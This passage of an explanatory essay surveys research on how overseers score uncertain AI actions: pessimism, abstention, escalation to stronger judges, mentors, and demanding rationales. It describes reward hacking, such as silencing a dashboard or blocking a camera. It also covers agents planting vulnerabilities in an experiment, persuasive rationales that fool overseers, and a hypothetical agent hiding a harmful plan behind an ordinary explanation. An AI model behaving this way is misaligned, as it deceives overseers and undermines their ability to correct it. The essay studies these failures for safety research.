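The adversary raises the chance that the settings only silence the dashboard from 20% to about 65%. The average reward under the altered probabilities is about −3.0, and adding the penalty for altering them, about 4.7, gives a score of about 1.8. When β is very large, the penalty prevents any change and the score is the plain average. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the score approaches the worst case. Re-indexing scores higher whenever β is below about 36.

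If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution, the formula simplifies to

average − variance/(2β).

For the new configuration this gives 6 − 64/20 = 2.8 at β = 10. The Gaussian version is too lenient here because the configuration's values aren't bell-shaped. The bad outcome lies 16 points below the average and the good one only 4 points above it, but the formula uses only the average and the variance, so it doesn't account for this asymmetry. At small values of β, the formula is too harsh.

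| β | Exact score | Gaussian score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −6.8 | −10 |
| 1 | −8.4 | −26 |

A score of −26 makes no sense for an action whose worst possible value is −10. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this flaw with a similar example, in which eight of ten reward models give an answer a high score and two give it a low one. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small groups of reward models, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%.

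Their derivation helps less in deciding how pessimistic to be. Chatbot training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, whose strength is also written β. Hahami and colleagues use the same number for the penalty and the pessimism, which gives them a default level of pessimism with nothing left to tune. They acknowledge that the two play different roles and needn't be equal. An overseer with good reason to distrust its forecasts might want strong pessimism even when the penalty is weak.

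Whichever formula it uses, the overseer should apply it only to epistemic uncertainty. Otherwise, with k = 1, the maintenance job that fails on random nights would also score −2, and the company would lose a job worth about 6 a night.

### What pessimism did to reward hacking

Several studies have tested pessimism using best-of-N, a method that requires no further training. A model writes N answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it has overrated, as more configurations did in the database example.

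Yu and colleagues had a small model from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B, write up to 512 answers to each problem. They then subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward, based on the prediction error they use to detect unusual answers. On grade-school mathematics, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1%. Accuracy still fell from its peak when the number of answers was large, but by 1.5 points with the penalty compared with 7.7 points without it.

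The 9.6-point gain overstates what pessimism adds in practice. A developer using the plain reward model could have stopped at the best value of N and reached 79.3%, only 1.8 points below the penalized result. But finding that value requires problems with known answers, and an overseer facing unfamiliar actions may not have any. Then a method that keeps working at large N is more useful than the 1.8-point difference implies.

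When Yu and colleagues gave the pessimism penalty 20% of the weight in the combined score, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5%, only slightly above the 71.2% without it. Accuracy rose to 76.0% at a weight of 40% and 81.0% at 80%, then fell slightly to 79.8% when they used the penalty alone. The best of these settings therefore relied mostly on the penalty, but the reward model still contributed something.

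On harder problems, the reward model reduced accuracy. On competition mathematics, choosing the most typical answer was right 11.9% of the time, and adding the reward lowered that to 10.1%. On the mostly non-mathematical problems, adding it halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. An overseer whose forecasts are this poor would do better to ignore them than to discount them. But choosing the most typical answer works only if the model's typical answers are reasonably good, and it misses excellent answers that are unusual.

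Yu and colleagues also prove that, if rewards are a weighted sum of known features and other strong assumptions hold, the advantage of caution over ordinary best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N). The largest of N normally distributed errors also grows as √(log N), so the theorem fits the idea that pessimism helps by cancelling errors that search has selected.

Liu and colleagues use their confidence intervals for the same purpose, choosing the answer whose interval has the highest lower end. They prove that the expected gap between this choice and the best available one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, so halving the gap takes about four times as many comparisons. This guarantee depends on the same assumption about features. They also report that the method improved on ordinary best-of-N across various settings.

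Selecting answers is an easier test than training, because an agent that trains on penalized scores for a long time has the opportunity to find answers that both the reward model and the penalty miss. The Llama model in the experiments by Yu and colleagues never learned from the penalized scores.

Singha trained agents on pessimistic scores in the grid world with deceptive rewards, where a trap was worth 4 points and the real goal was worth 10. The pessimistic score is an action's average value divided by 1 + λU, where U is the combined measure of disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the largest grid, visits to the traps over the last 100 rounds of training fell from about 4,290 to 274, a 93.6% reduction. The average reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23.

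Reaching the goal was worth 10, so the cautious agent's average reward of 1.23 suggests that it often didn't get there. Singha considers the low reward a sign of success, since most of the ordinary agent's reward came from the traps, but an agent that never moved would have avoided the traps too. The paper also gives two different counts of the cautious agent's trap visits on a grid of that size, 274 in one place and 10 in another, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

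Dividing by uncertainty can also make a bad action look better, a problem the overseer could avoid by subtracting a penalty instead. If an action's average is 6 and λU is 8, division lowers the score to 0.67, and no amount of uncertainty can bring it below zero. If the average is −6, the same division raises the score to −0.67. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the average is positive.

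None of these rules helps when the overseer is confidently wrong. For example, the five reward models gave the new configuration 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10 because they all mistook a quiet dashboard for a fast database. The worst-case rule gives it 8, and subtracting two standard deviations from the average gives 7.6. The overseer would have to subtract more than about 5.7 standard deviations to bring the score below the 5 for re-indexing, and an overseer that strict would reject nearly everything else as well. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking the lowest score did worse than taking the average when the reward models were too few or too alike. They attribute this to the rule discarding every score except the lowest.

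### When every action might be the wrong one

Pessimism can also fail when the overseer's uncertainty is entirely accurate. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) constructs a task where this happens. The paper studies when examples of good and bad answers are enough to learn to pick a good answer to a new question. Every answer is either good (1) or bad (0), and the pessimistic rule gives each answer the lowest score consistent with the examples seen so far.

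Their task has infinitely many questions, each with the same two answers, A and B. On every question but one, A is good and B may be good or bad. On the remaining question, B is good and A may be good or bad. The learner doesn't know which question is the exception.

Now the learner faces a new question, and the examples haven't revealed the exception. A gets 0 because it could be bad if this question is the exception. B also gets 0 because it could be bad if the question is ordinary, which is much more likely. At least one of the answers is good, but the pessimistic learner has no reason to prefer either. However many ordinary questions it studies, it will be in the same position on the next new one.

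A much simpler learner would do well by always choosing A, which can be wrong on only one question. If that question came up often enough to matter, it would probably appear among the examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove the general result for a learner that uses examples to learn which of two answers is good when the other is bad. It then compares the candidates in pairs and picks the one with the most wins. For this task, it can reach any desired level of accuracy from a finite number of examples.

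The worst-case rule fails here because it ignores how unlikely the exception is. Suppose a new question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the exception, and an answer that could be good or bad is good half the time. A is then good with probability 0.9995 and B with probability 0.5005. Subtracting one standard deviation gives A a score of about 0.98 and B a score near zero, so a pessimistic learner that uses probabilities easily chooses A. The construction is therefore a strong argument against the worst-case rule but a much weaker one against the milder rules, at least where the overseer has probabilities it can trust.

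In another of their tasks, the worst-case rule is exactly right. Each question has a numbered list of possible answers, which are good up to some point and bad after it, and that point varies unpredictably between questions. A reward function learned only from past examples can't locate the point on a new question. But if any candidate is good, the lowest-numbered one must be. The worst-case rule gives that candidate a score of 1 and the rest 0.

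An engineer faces something like this when choosing among settings that run from mild to aggressive, where the mildest is safe if any of them is. The choice between the new configuration and re-indexing is closer to the task with A and B, because either could be the wrong one. Re-indexing can halt the database if the disk is full, so an overseer who hasn't checked the disk and considers every possibility might give both actions −10. Training depends on how scores compare, so the agent can't learn which action to prefer from two equal scores. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge how likely each disaster is.

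### Low ratings for whatever the overseer can't follow

A simpler form of pessimism, which needs no probabilities, is for the overseer to give a low rating to any action whose rationale it can't follow. This limits the agent to actions the overseer can understand, but defenders of this rule say the limit is acceptable because developers can strengthen the overseer later, for example by giving it AI assistants.

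Christiano doubts that "understanding an action" has a clear meaning, and he also thinks the low-rating rule would rule out too many useful actions. Some actions work reliably even though it is very hard to discover why, and he finds it plausible that intelligent human behavior depends heavily on them. An agent trained under this rule could never use them. Strengthening the overseer might not solve this, because by the time it can explain today's puzzling actions, the agent will also be more capable and will have found new actions that work for even more complicated reasons.

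Suppose the odd-looking memory limit does suit the hardware and is worth 8. Under the low-rating rule, the company keeps re-indexing and gets 5, while a competitor that rewards whatever works gets 8. If such cases are common, the safer method will be less competitive, meaning it will fall further short of the capability of ordinary training, and developers will be tempted not to use it.

One way to narrow the gap is to give the overseer everything the agent learned from, so that it could check the records of the agent's trials and see that the setting works. Christiano replies that the same data doesn't guarantee the same knowledge. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to capture patterns that help it choose good actions, and an overseer that reads the data and reasons about it explicitly may miss some of them. If a model trained on past data can predict a good result and the overseer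 can't, the agent has no incentive to use what it knows for the overseer's benefit.

Christiano therefore sees a dilemma. An overseer that marks down whatever it can't follow gives up useful actions, but if it trusts results it can't explain, it may reward harmful ones, such as disabling the attack detector. He would prefer an overseer that knows everything the agent knows about how good an action is, but he treats how to build one as an unsolved problem.

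The dilemma is real, but the size of the loss depends on how often the best action is one the overseer can't understand, and Christiano gives no estimate of that. Low ratings for such actions also don't prevent harmful actions that look ordinary, such as the change that leaks customers' identities.

Lindner is more optimistic about low ratings, partly because he expects that overseers won't need a special rule to give them to the early steps of a hack, which look odd. He told Filan that highly capable systems might find ways to make such steps look as good as honest ones, but that MONA gives them no incentive to prepare a later hack.

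Under MONA, an overseer can discourage an odd step by rating it only slightly lower than the alternatives. In the camera game, the ordinary agent eventually gains an extra 0.90 by blocking the camera, so an overseer would have to penalize that move by more than 0.90 to discourage it. Under MONA, training favors an honest move if the overseer rates blocking the camera even 0.01 lower. A mild, vague distrust of odd behavior can therefore prevent multi-step hacks. It is less effective against single-step hacks, where the apparent benefit is part of the same score. For example, the new configuration looks 1 point better than re-indexing, so the overseer has to subtract more than 1 point to discourage it.

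Filan pointed out that this distrust can make an agent perform worse. In Filan's example, an AI proposes a weird business plan that a simulator predicts will do very well, but the overseer is skeptical because the plan is so unusual. Lindner noted that people can recognize good ideas they would never have had. That applies only to plans people come to appreciate once they see them, so it doesn't cover the unexplained memory limit, which looks no better after careful study.

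Filan and Lindner also compared MONA with what Filan called conservative methods, in which an agent avoids strange actions because it can't rule out a very low reward. Filan thought MONA would probably perform better than most of these methods, depending on how the overseer makes its forecasts. Lindner thought MONA and conservative methods approach safety in similar ways. Conservative methods keep the ordinary reward but optimize it less strongly, and he thought their main difficulty would be keeping agents safe while still letting them plan ahead at least a little. Under MONA, the overseer's forecasts replace that planning.

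Lindner suggested combining pessimism with MONA. An agent could be conservative about the part of the reward it doesn't trust and use the overseer's forecasts to recover some of the lost performance. The database example suggests that the forecasts need some pessimism too, since MONA with an average forecast still prefers the new configuration. Replacing the 6 in r^A with a lower confidence bound would be a small change to the objective. The MONA experiments used forecasts without a pessimism penalty, and Yu, Singha and Liu tested pessimism without MONA, so neither set of results shows how well the combination would work.

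## Can the overseer decline to score, or ask someone else?

An overseer may have no good grounds for giving even a low score to an action whose consequences it cannot predict. It could instead abstain, either by leaving the action unscored or by passing it to someone better placed to judge. Training can still make an unscored action more or less likely, because it compares actions with one another and the alternatives get scores.

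### What a missing score does

A simple policy holds one number for each action, called a logit, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. This is a softmax policy. Policy-gradient training, which developers use for most language models, samples an action and adjusts the logits according to that action's advantage, which is its score minus a reference score called the baseline. The expected push on an action's logit is

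π(a) × (A(a) − Ā),

where π(a) is the action's probability, A(a) is its advantage, and Ā is the average advantage of all the actions, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the agent picks the new configuration with probability 0.4 and re-indexing with probability 0.6. The overseer gives re-indexing its usual 5 and leaves the configuration unscored, so the configuration adds nothing to the update. If there is no baseline, this is the same as giving it an advantage of 0. The average advantage is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the push on the configuration is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2. If the overseer had given the configuration its average value of 6, the push would have been +0.24. Declining to score therefore discourages the configuration five times as strongly as the average score would have encouraged it.

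Dropping a sample has the same expected effect as giving it the baseline score, or a score of zero if there is no baseline. For two actions with these probabilities, the push on the configuration is 0.24 times the gap between its score and the score for re-indexing. With a baseline of 5, re-indexing and the unscored configuration both have an advantage of zero, so there is no push on the configuration.

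The overseer could also refuse the configuration and have the system run re-indexing as a fallback. The developer must then decide whether the resulting score of 5 counts for the action the agent proposed or the one the system carried out. The table shows the push on the configuration in each case. A program would get a baseline of 3 if it recorded unscored actions as zeros and took the average.

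| Treatment of the configuration | No baseline | Baseline of 3 | Baseline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Dropped, or given the baseline score | −1.2 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Fallback runs, proposal gets the credit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback runs, re-indexing gets the credit | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0 |

A baseline can also be too high. Suppose the disk is nearly full, so the overseer scores re-indexing at only 2 on this database, but the baseline stays at 5 because the program averages it over many databases. Dropping the configuration now pushes it up by 0.24 × (5 − 2) = 0.72. The agent learns to favor actions the overseer can't score whenever the ones it can score are scoring poorly. Crediting a proposal with the fallback's result creates the same incentive if the fallback is better than anything the agent would otherwise do. In both cases, favoring such actions is a form of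 single-step reward hacking.

To make abstention neutral, the developer has to compute the baseline from the scored alternatives in the same situation, which is possible if the agent tries several actions in each situation. Even then, the unscored action's probability can change, because it also depends on the other actions' logits. If training raises the logit of a common action and lowers that of a rare one by the same amount, every action except the common one becomes less likely, including the unscored one.

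### What an answer is worth

An overseer that declines to score an action learns nothing more about its consequences. Asking someone who knows takes time or money, but the overseer can work out how much it should spend.

If the overseer could find out by asking whether the new configuration works, it would approve the settings 80% of the time, for a value of 10, and choose re-indexing the other 20%, for a value of 5. The average would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, compared with 6 for the better option without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it loses less than 3 in value. For a pessimistic overseer that would otherwise choose re-indexing, asking raises the average by 4.

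But advisers make mistakes. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, whether or not the configuration should be approved, acting on the advice yields 7*q* + 2 points on average. An adviser who is right 90% of the time adds 2.3 points, and one who is right less than about 57% of the time adds nothing. An adviser who judges by the same dashboard also adds nothing, because they would approve the configuration every time.

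An answer that applies to many cases can be worth far more than 3 points. If the agent manages 1,000 similar databases, one question about the configuration is worth about 3,000 points. No adviser could give such an answer for the maintenance job that fails on random nights.

The overseer has to use its own probabilities in this calculation, so an overconfident overseer asks too rarely. If it were 99% sure that the configuration works, it would value the answer at only 0.15. If it had never thought of the harm, it would see no reason to ask about it.

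The wording of the question also matters. If the overseer asks an experienced engineer whether the settings work, the engineer may supply the missing fact. If the overseer instead asks what the engineer would do, the answer might just be to re-index, which is worth 5, less than the 6 the overseer could expect without asking. Most of the theory on asking for help assumes the second kind of question, which is mainly useful for avoiding disasters.

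### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when its worst-case estimate is too low. The mentor can be a person or a policy that developers already know is safe. The agent, rather than an overseer, decides when to ask, and it learns from rewards it observes.

The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow any series of actions. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It then selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts, and prefers the plan with the highest score. The agent therefore ignores very improbable disasters unless β is close to 1.

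To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4 and the mentor's estimated value is 0.7. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers when the margin is below 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3/2, or 15%.

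Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. The probability that it never does so is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to one particular world-model. This model matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward. As long as the event hasn't happened, the evidence fits this model exactly as well as it fits the truth, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent considers, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers.

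The theorem could cover a harm like the timing leak, because nobody has to describe the event in advance or even recognize it when it happens. But *w* may be tiny. If it is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to give a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could help by raising the probability of the true model.

The proofs also assume that the real world and the mentor's policy are both among the models the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. In general, no computer could carry out the calculation. The performance results hold only in the limit and don't show how long the agent will need. The mentor may also cause the event.

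The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace these calculations over possible worlds with a measure of how far a situation is from those the agent has asked about. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. The agent never observes an action's probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through all *T* steps without catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

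In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a fraction of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. Suppose the possible situations form a line of 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has on average a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that has asked about few of the sections guesses wrong about half the time. After a million steps, it has made about half a million mistakes, and its chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about four in a million.

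Plaut and colleagues get around this by adding two assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor's action in situation *x*′ is used in situation *x*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

L × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where L is a constant. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that isn't too complicated. One measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. If it is finite, the result holds as long as the situations aren't too concentrated in a small region. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, allows an adversary to choose them freely.

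Their algorithm predicts the mentor's action and usually follows the prediction. It asks for help if the mentor has never recommended that action in a nearby situation, and it also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions. Better predictions limit the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one can do. If *n* numbers describe a situation and everything else except *T* is constant, the bounds are

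regret: of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

questions: of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T.

Both the total regret and the fraction of steps with a question therefore approach zero as *T* grows. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives an algorithm whose regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) × log T and whose number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This algorithm asks less often than the earlier one but approaches the mentor's level of safety a little more slowly.

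These rates are encouraging only when *n* is small. With one dimension and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 bounds allow 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01, while the later bounds allow about 32,000 questions and a regret of 0.03. With ten dimensions, they allow about 720,000 and 530,000 questions respectively, both with a regret of about 0.5. An agent might do better than its bound, but describing the state of a real database would take many more than ten numbers.

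The follow-up also proves that, even when some mistakes are permanent, the agent's average shortfall in reward approaches zero compared with a mentor who started from the same place and made every decision. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's, which compare the agent and the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent stuck in a hopeless position counts as performing perfectly, because the mentor couldn't do any better there. Cohen and Hutter rely on their separate safety theorem to keep the agent out of such positions.

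An overseer could apply the same rule by scoring actions in familiar situations and consulting an expert about the rest. It would need a good measure of how far a situation is from familiar ones, which both papers assume the agent has. If the measure ignored disk space, the overseer wouldn't ask about re-indexing on a full disk. Both guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so the overseer won't learn about timing leaks from a mentor who has never heard of them.

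### A fallback that adjusts to observed harm

If harm is mild and visible, a system can use it to set its level of caution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an agent propose several actions and rate the usefulness *U* of each. A panel of weaker overseers scores the proposals and a safe fallback action. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

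U − λ × Δ.

Δ measures how differently the panel scores the action and the fallback. It is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. The number λ sets how much this counts, and after every step the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and replaces λ with

λ + η × (loss − target),

where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 10%, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful step, and λ stops drifting when about one step in ten does harm.

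Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first N steps is at most

target + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/N,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If λ̄ is 1 and λ starts at 0 with the same step size, the excess over the target is at most 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 1 after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses. But it requires a fallback that never does harm, and a panel that gives every other action at least a slightly different score from the fallback.

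They tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions' usefulness, and five instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
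|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates came close to the targets in both games. The 15% target did not reduce reward in the first game, while the 10% target reduced it by about a quarter in the second. However, the setup made the observed losses unusually reliable. Sonnet itself labeled the violations, the fallback was the action with the fewest labeled violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the fallback counted as harmless by definition.

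Limiting unsafe actions reduced performance more in a programming test with 300 real software issues. Half the time, Overman and Bayati secretly told the agent to plant a vulnerability in its most thorough solution. Always choosing that solution fixed 29.0% of the issues, and always choosing the fallback fixed 12.0%. With a 5% target, the system accepted a sabotaged solution in 5.0% of cases and fixed 14.3%, only slightly more than the fallback alone. This may be partly because Δ measures the size of a difference but not its direction. An action that every overseer rates far above the fallback gets the same penalty as one they all rate equally far below it.

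The method also depends on measuring the harm. If the company measured losses by its dashboard, the configuration that silences the dashboard would appear harmless, λ would fall, and the next hack would receive a smaller penalty. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed loss average out over time, but a consistent error can permanently raise the real loss by up to the size of the error. They also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

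### Passing the case to a stronger judge

Human experts can't review every doubtful action in a large training run, so developers have looked for ways to send doubtful cases to a more capable model. They need a rule for when to accept the weaker judge's verdict. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set a confidence threshold using examples with known human verdicts. For each possible threshold, they calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the verdicts the judge would give. This extends the 3/*n* rule to cases with some errors. If 15 of 300 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% upper limit is about 7.6%. They lower the threshold for as long as the limit stays below the target error rate. Cases that miss the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and the last judge can abstain.

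Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement with people. Their chain of three models met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but it gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the pairs. Using GPT-4 alone and trusting its confidence without adjustment covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of the splits.

Gathering more evidence can recover some of the undecided cases. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have an unsure judge search the web and try again before it abstains. With a 20% error limit, one judge could settle about 45% of the answers to a set of trivia questions without searching. Their proof covers a fixed pair of thresholds, one for each attempt. Since they choose the pair by trying many, they also report a stricter version that corrects for this. They suggest human review for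 the remaining cases, but their experiments leave them out.

A judge may also be able to narrow the choice without picking a winner. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer. It picks a winner only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates. In training, an overseer could give equal scores to the answers on the shortlist and lower scores to all others. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted comparisons, much as Jung and colleagues do.

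Guarantees of this kind generally assume that new cases resemble the labeled examples. Unfamiliar actions break this assumption. Training also breaks it, because it favors the answers a judge overrates. A 5% error rate among ordinary answers could therefore become much higher as the agent learns.

In a recent test, the savings depended heavily on the kind of case. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired JEV, a fast judge that returns probabilities without reasoning, with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On 570 pairs from two new and harder sources, JEV had to send 74% for the combination to match GPT-6, which saved only a quarter of the cost.

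JEV's confidence was a weaker guide to whether it was right when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and when judges had to assess prose without a reference text. In the second case, every language-model judge the team tested was close to guessing but still confident. GPT-6 was also more likely than JEV to be very confident when it was wrong. On pairs of answers, GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25–41% of its errors, compared with 12–21% for JEV. So although a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, its mistakes may be harder to catch.

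Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used escalation during training. Their reward model compares two answers and estimates how far the comparison lies from its training data. It sends unfamiliar comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but keeps familiar ones even when the two answers are close in quality, since a stronger judge may not help with those. On a difficult set of comparisons, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most unfamiliar 44% to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1%.

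The benefit to the trained agent was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, its win rate was 28.1% without escalation and 29.8% when the reward model escalated 18% of comparisons. Escalating a similar number at random gave 28.5%. Uncertainty-based escalation beat random escalation on most measures.

In Xu and colleagues' method, an answer's advantage is its average estimated lead over the other answers to the same question. If DeepSeek-R1, the stronger judge, picks one answer over another, the training program records a large, fixed lead, however narrow the preference, so a mistaken verdict can do a lot of damage. If DeepSeek-R1 calls a tie, the program records a lead of zero. The advantages within each group of answers always add up to zero, so an answer that ties with all the others gets exactly the average advantage, and its logit isn't pushed up or down. A tie therefore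 works as a neutral abstention when the stronger judge can't tell which answer is better either, whereas with a badly chosen baseline it could still push the logit.

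## Does it help to make the agent justify itself?

When neither the overseer nor a stronger judge can predict an action's consequences, the agent may still have useful information, because it chose the action, perhaps after trying thousands of others. The overseer could therefore require a rationale with every proposal. For example, an agent proposing a new configuration would explain why the change should speed up queries. The overseer would read both the configuration and the explanation, then set a score before anything runs.

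An overseer using MONA can ask the agent to justify its action, since the justification contains nothing about how the action turned out. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that asking for one can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent can raise its score by writing more persuasively, without choosing a better action.

### What a convincing rationale is worth

Suppose the agent can give a convincing rationale for 90% of the configurations that work and for 20% of those that only silence the dashboard. After a convincing rationale, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the new configuration works from 80% to

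(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.947,

so the average value rises from 6 to about 8.9. If the rationale isn't convincing, the chance drops to one in three and the average value to about −3.3.

An overseer that approves the configuration after a convincing rationale and otherwise chooses re-indexing gets 8.0 points on average. It would get 6 without rationales and 9 if it could find out for certain. A convincing rationale also reduces the standard deviation from 8 to about 4.5. After seeing one, a pessimistic overseer that subtracts half a standard deviation would raise its score for the configuration from 2 to 6.7, enough to prefer it to re-indexing.

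But training can change the 20%. For a configuration that only silences the dashboard, a convincing rationale scores about 12 points more than an unconvincing one with the same settings. The agent gains only 1 point by switching from re-indexing to the configuration when the overseer scores both by their averages. Training therefore affects the writing much more than the choice of action.

If bad configurations eventually come with convincing rationales as often as good ones do, 90% of the time, a convincing rationale carries no information and the correct score returns to 6. An overseer that hasn't noticed the change still gives convincing proposals 8.9. It also keeps rejecting the 10% of proposals that fail to convince it, so it averages 5.9 points, slightly less than if it had never asked for rationales.

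If *b* is the share of bad configurations with a convincing rationale, this overseer averages 8.6 − 3*b* points. Rationales help as long as *b* is below about 87%, but the overseer can't measure *b* without knowing which configurations were bad.

### What the agent won't or can't explain

Christiano saw two problems with using the agent's explanations as hints. One is that an overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent seeking approval has no reason to give one. If the new settings stop the dashboard from counting slow queries, the overseer needs to know that, but the agent will get more approval by writing about memory.

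The other problem is that the agent may be unable to explain what it knows, because a hint can't convey the complicated patterns the agent learned in training. The odd-looking memory limit might be a good choice because of a pattern across thousands of trials that the agent follows but can't describe, so it could say only that such settings have worked before.

A commenter in the same discussion described a more worrying case, in which an agent with a harmful goal could search through plans that serve the goal until it found one that looks good and has an ordinary explanation. It would then submit the plan and the explanation together. Neither giving low scores to confusing actions nor asking for reasons would stop this agent. The commenter compared this to lobbying and spy movies.

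Another participant replied that training would gradually remove the harmful goal. An agent that cared slightly more about looking good and slightly less about the goal would get more approval, so training would keep moving in that direction until the agent didn't pursue the goal at all.

This reply works only if the agent loses some approval by pursuing the harmful goal. If the best harmful plan and the best honest plan both score 8.9, training does not favor the honest one. The participant who replied also agreed that an agent much more powerful than its overseer would be unsafe, since an agent that searches hard enough for approval will find the overseer's flaws even if it has no harmful goal.

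### Explanations that readers can and can't check

Most experiments on explanations use questions with known answers, because researchers need to know whether the reader judged correctly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw its explanation. When the AI was wrong, the explanation raised the share of people who recovered from the error from 27.5% to 47.5%, which still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

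*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations led people to follow an AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. The 320 participants used a short table of facts about a student or an adult to predict whether the student had passed a course or the adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

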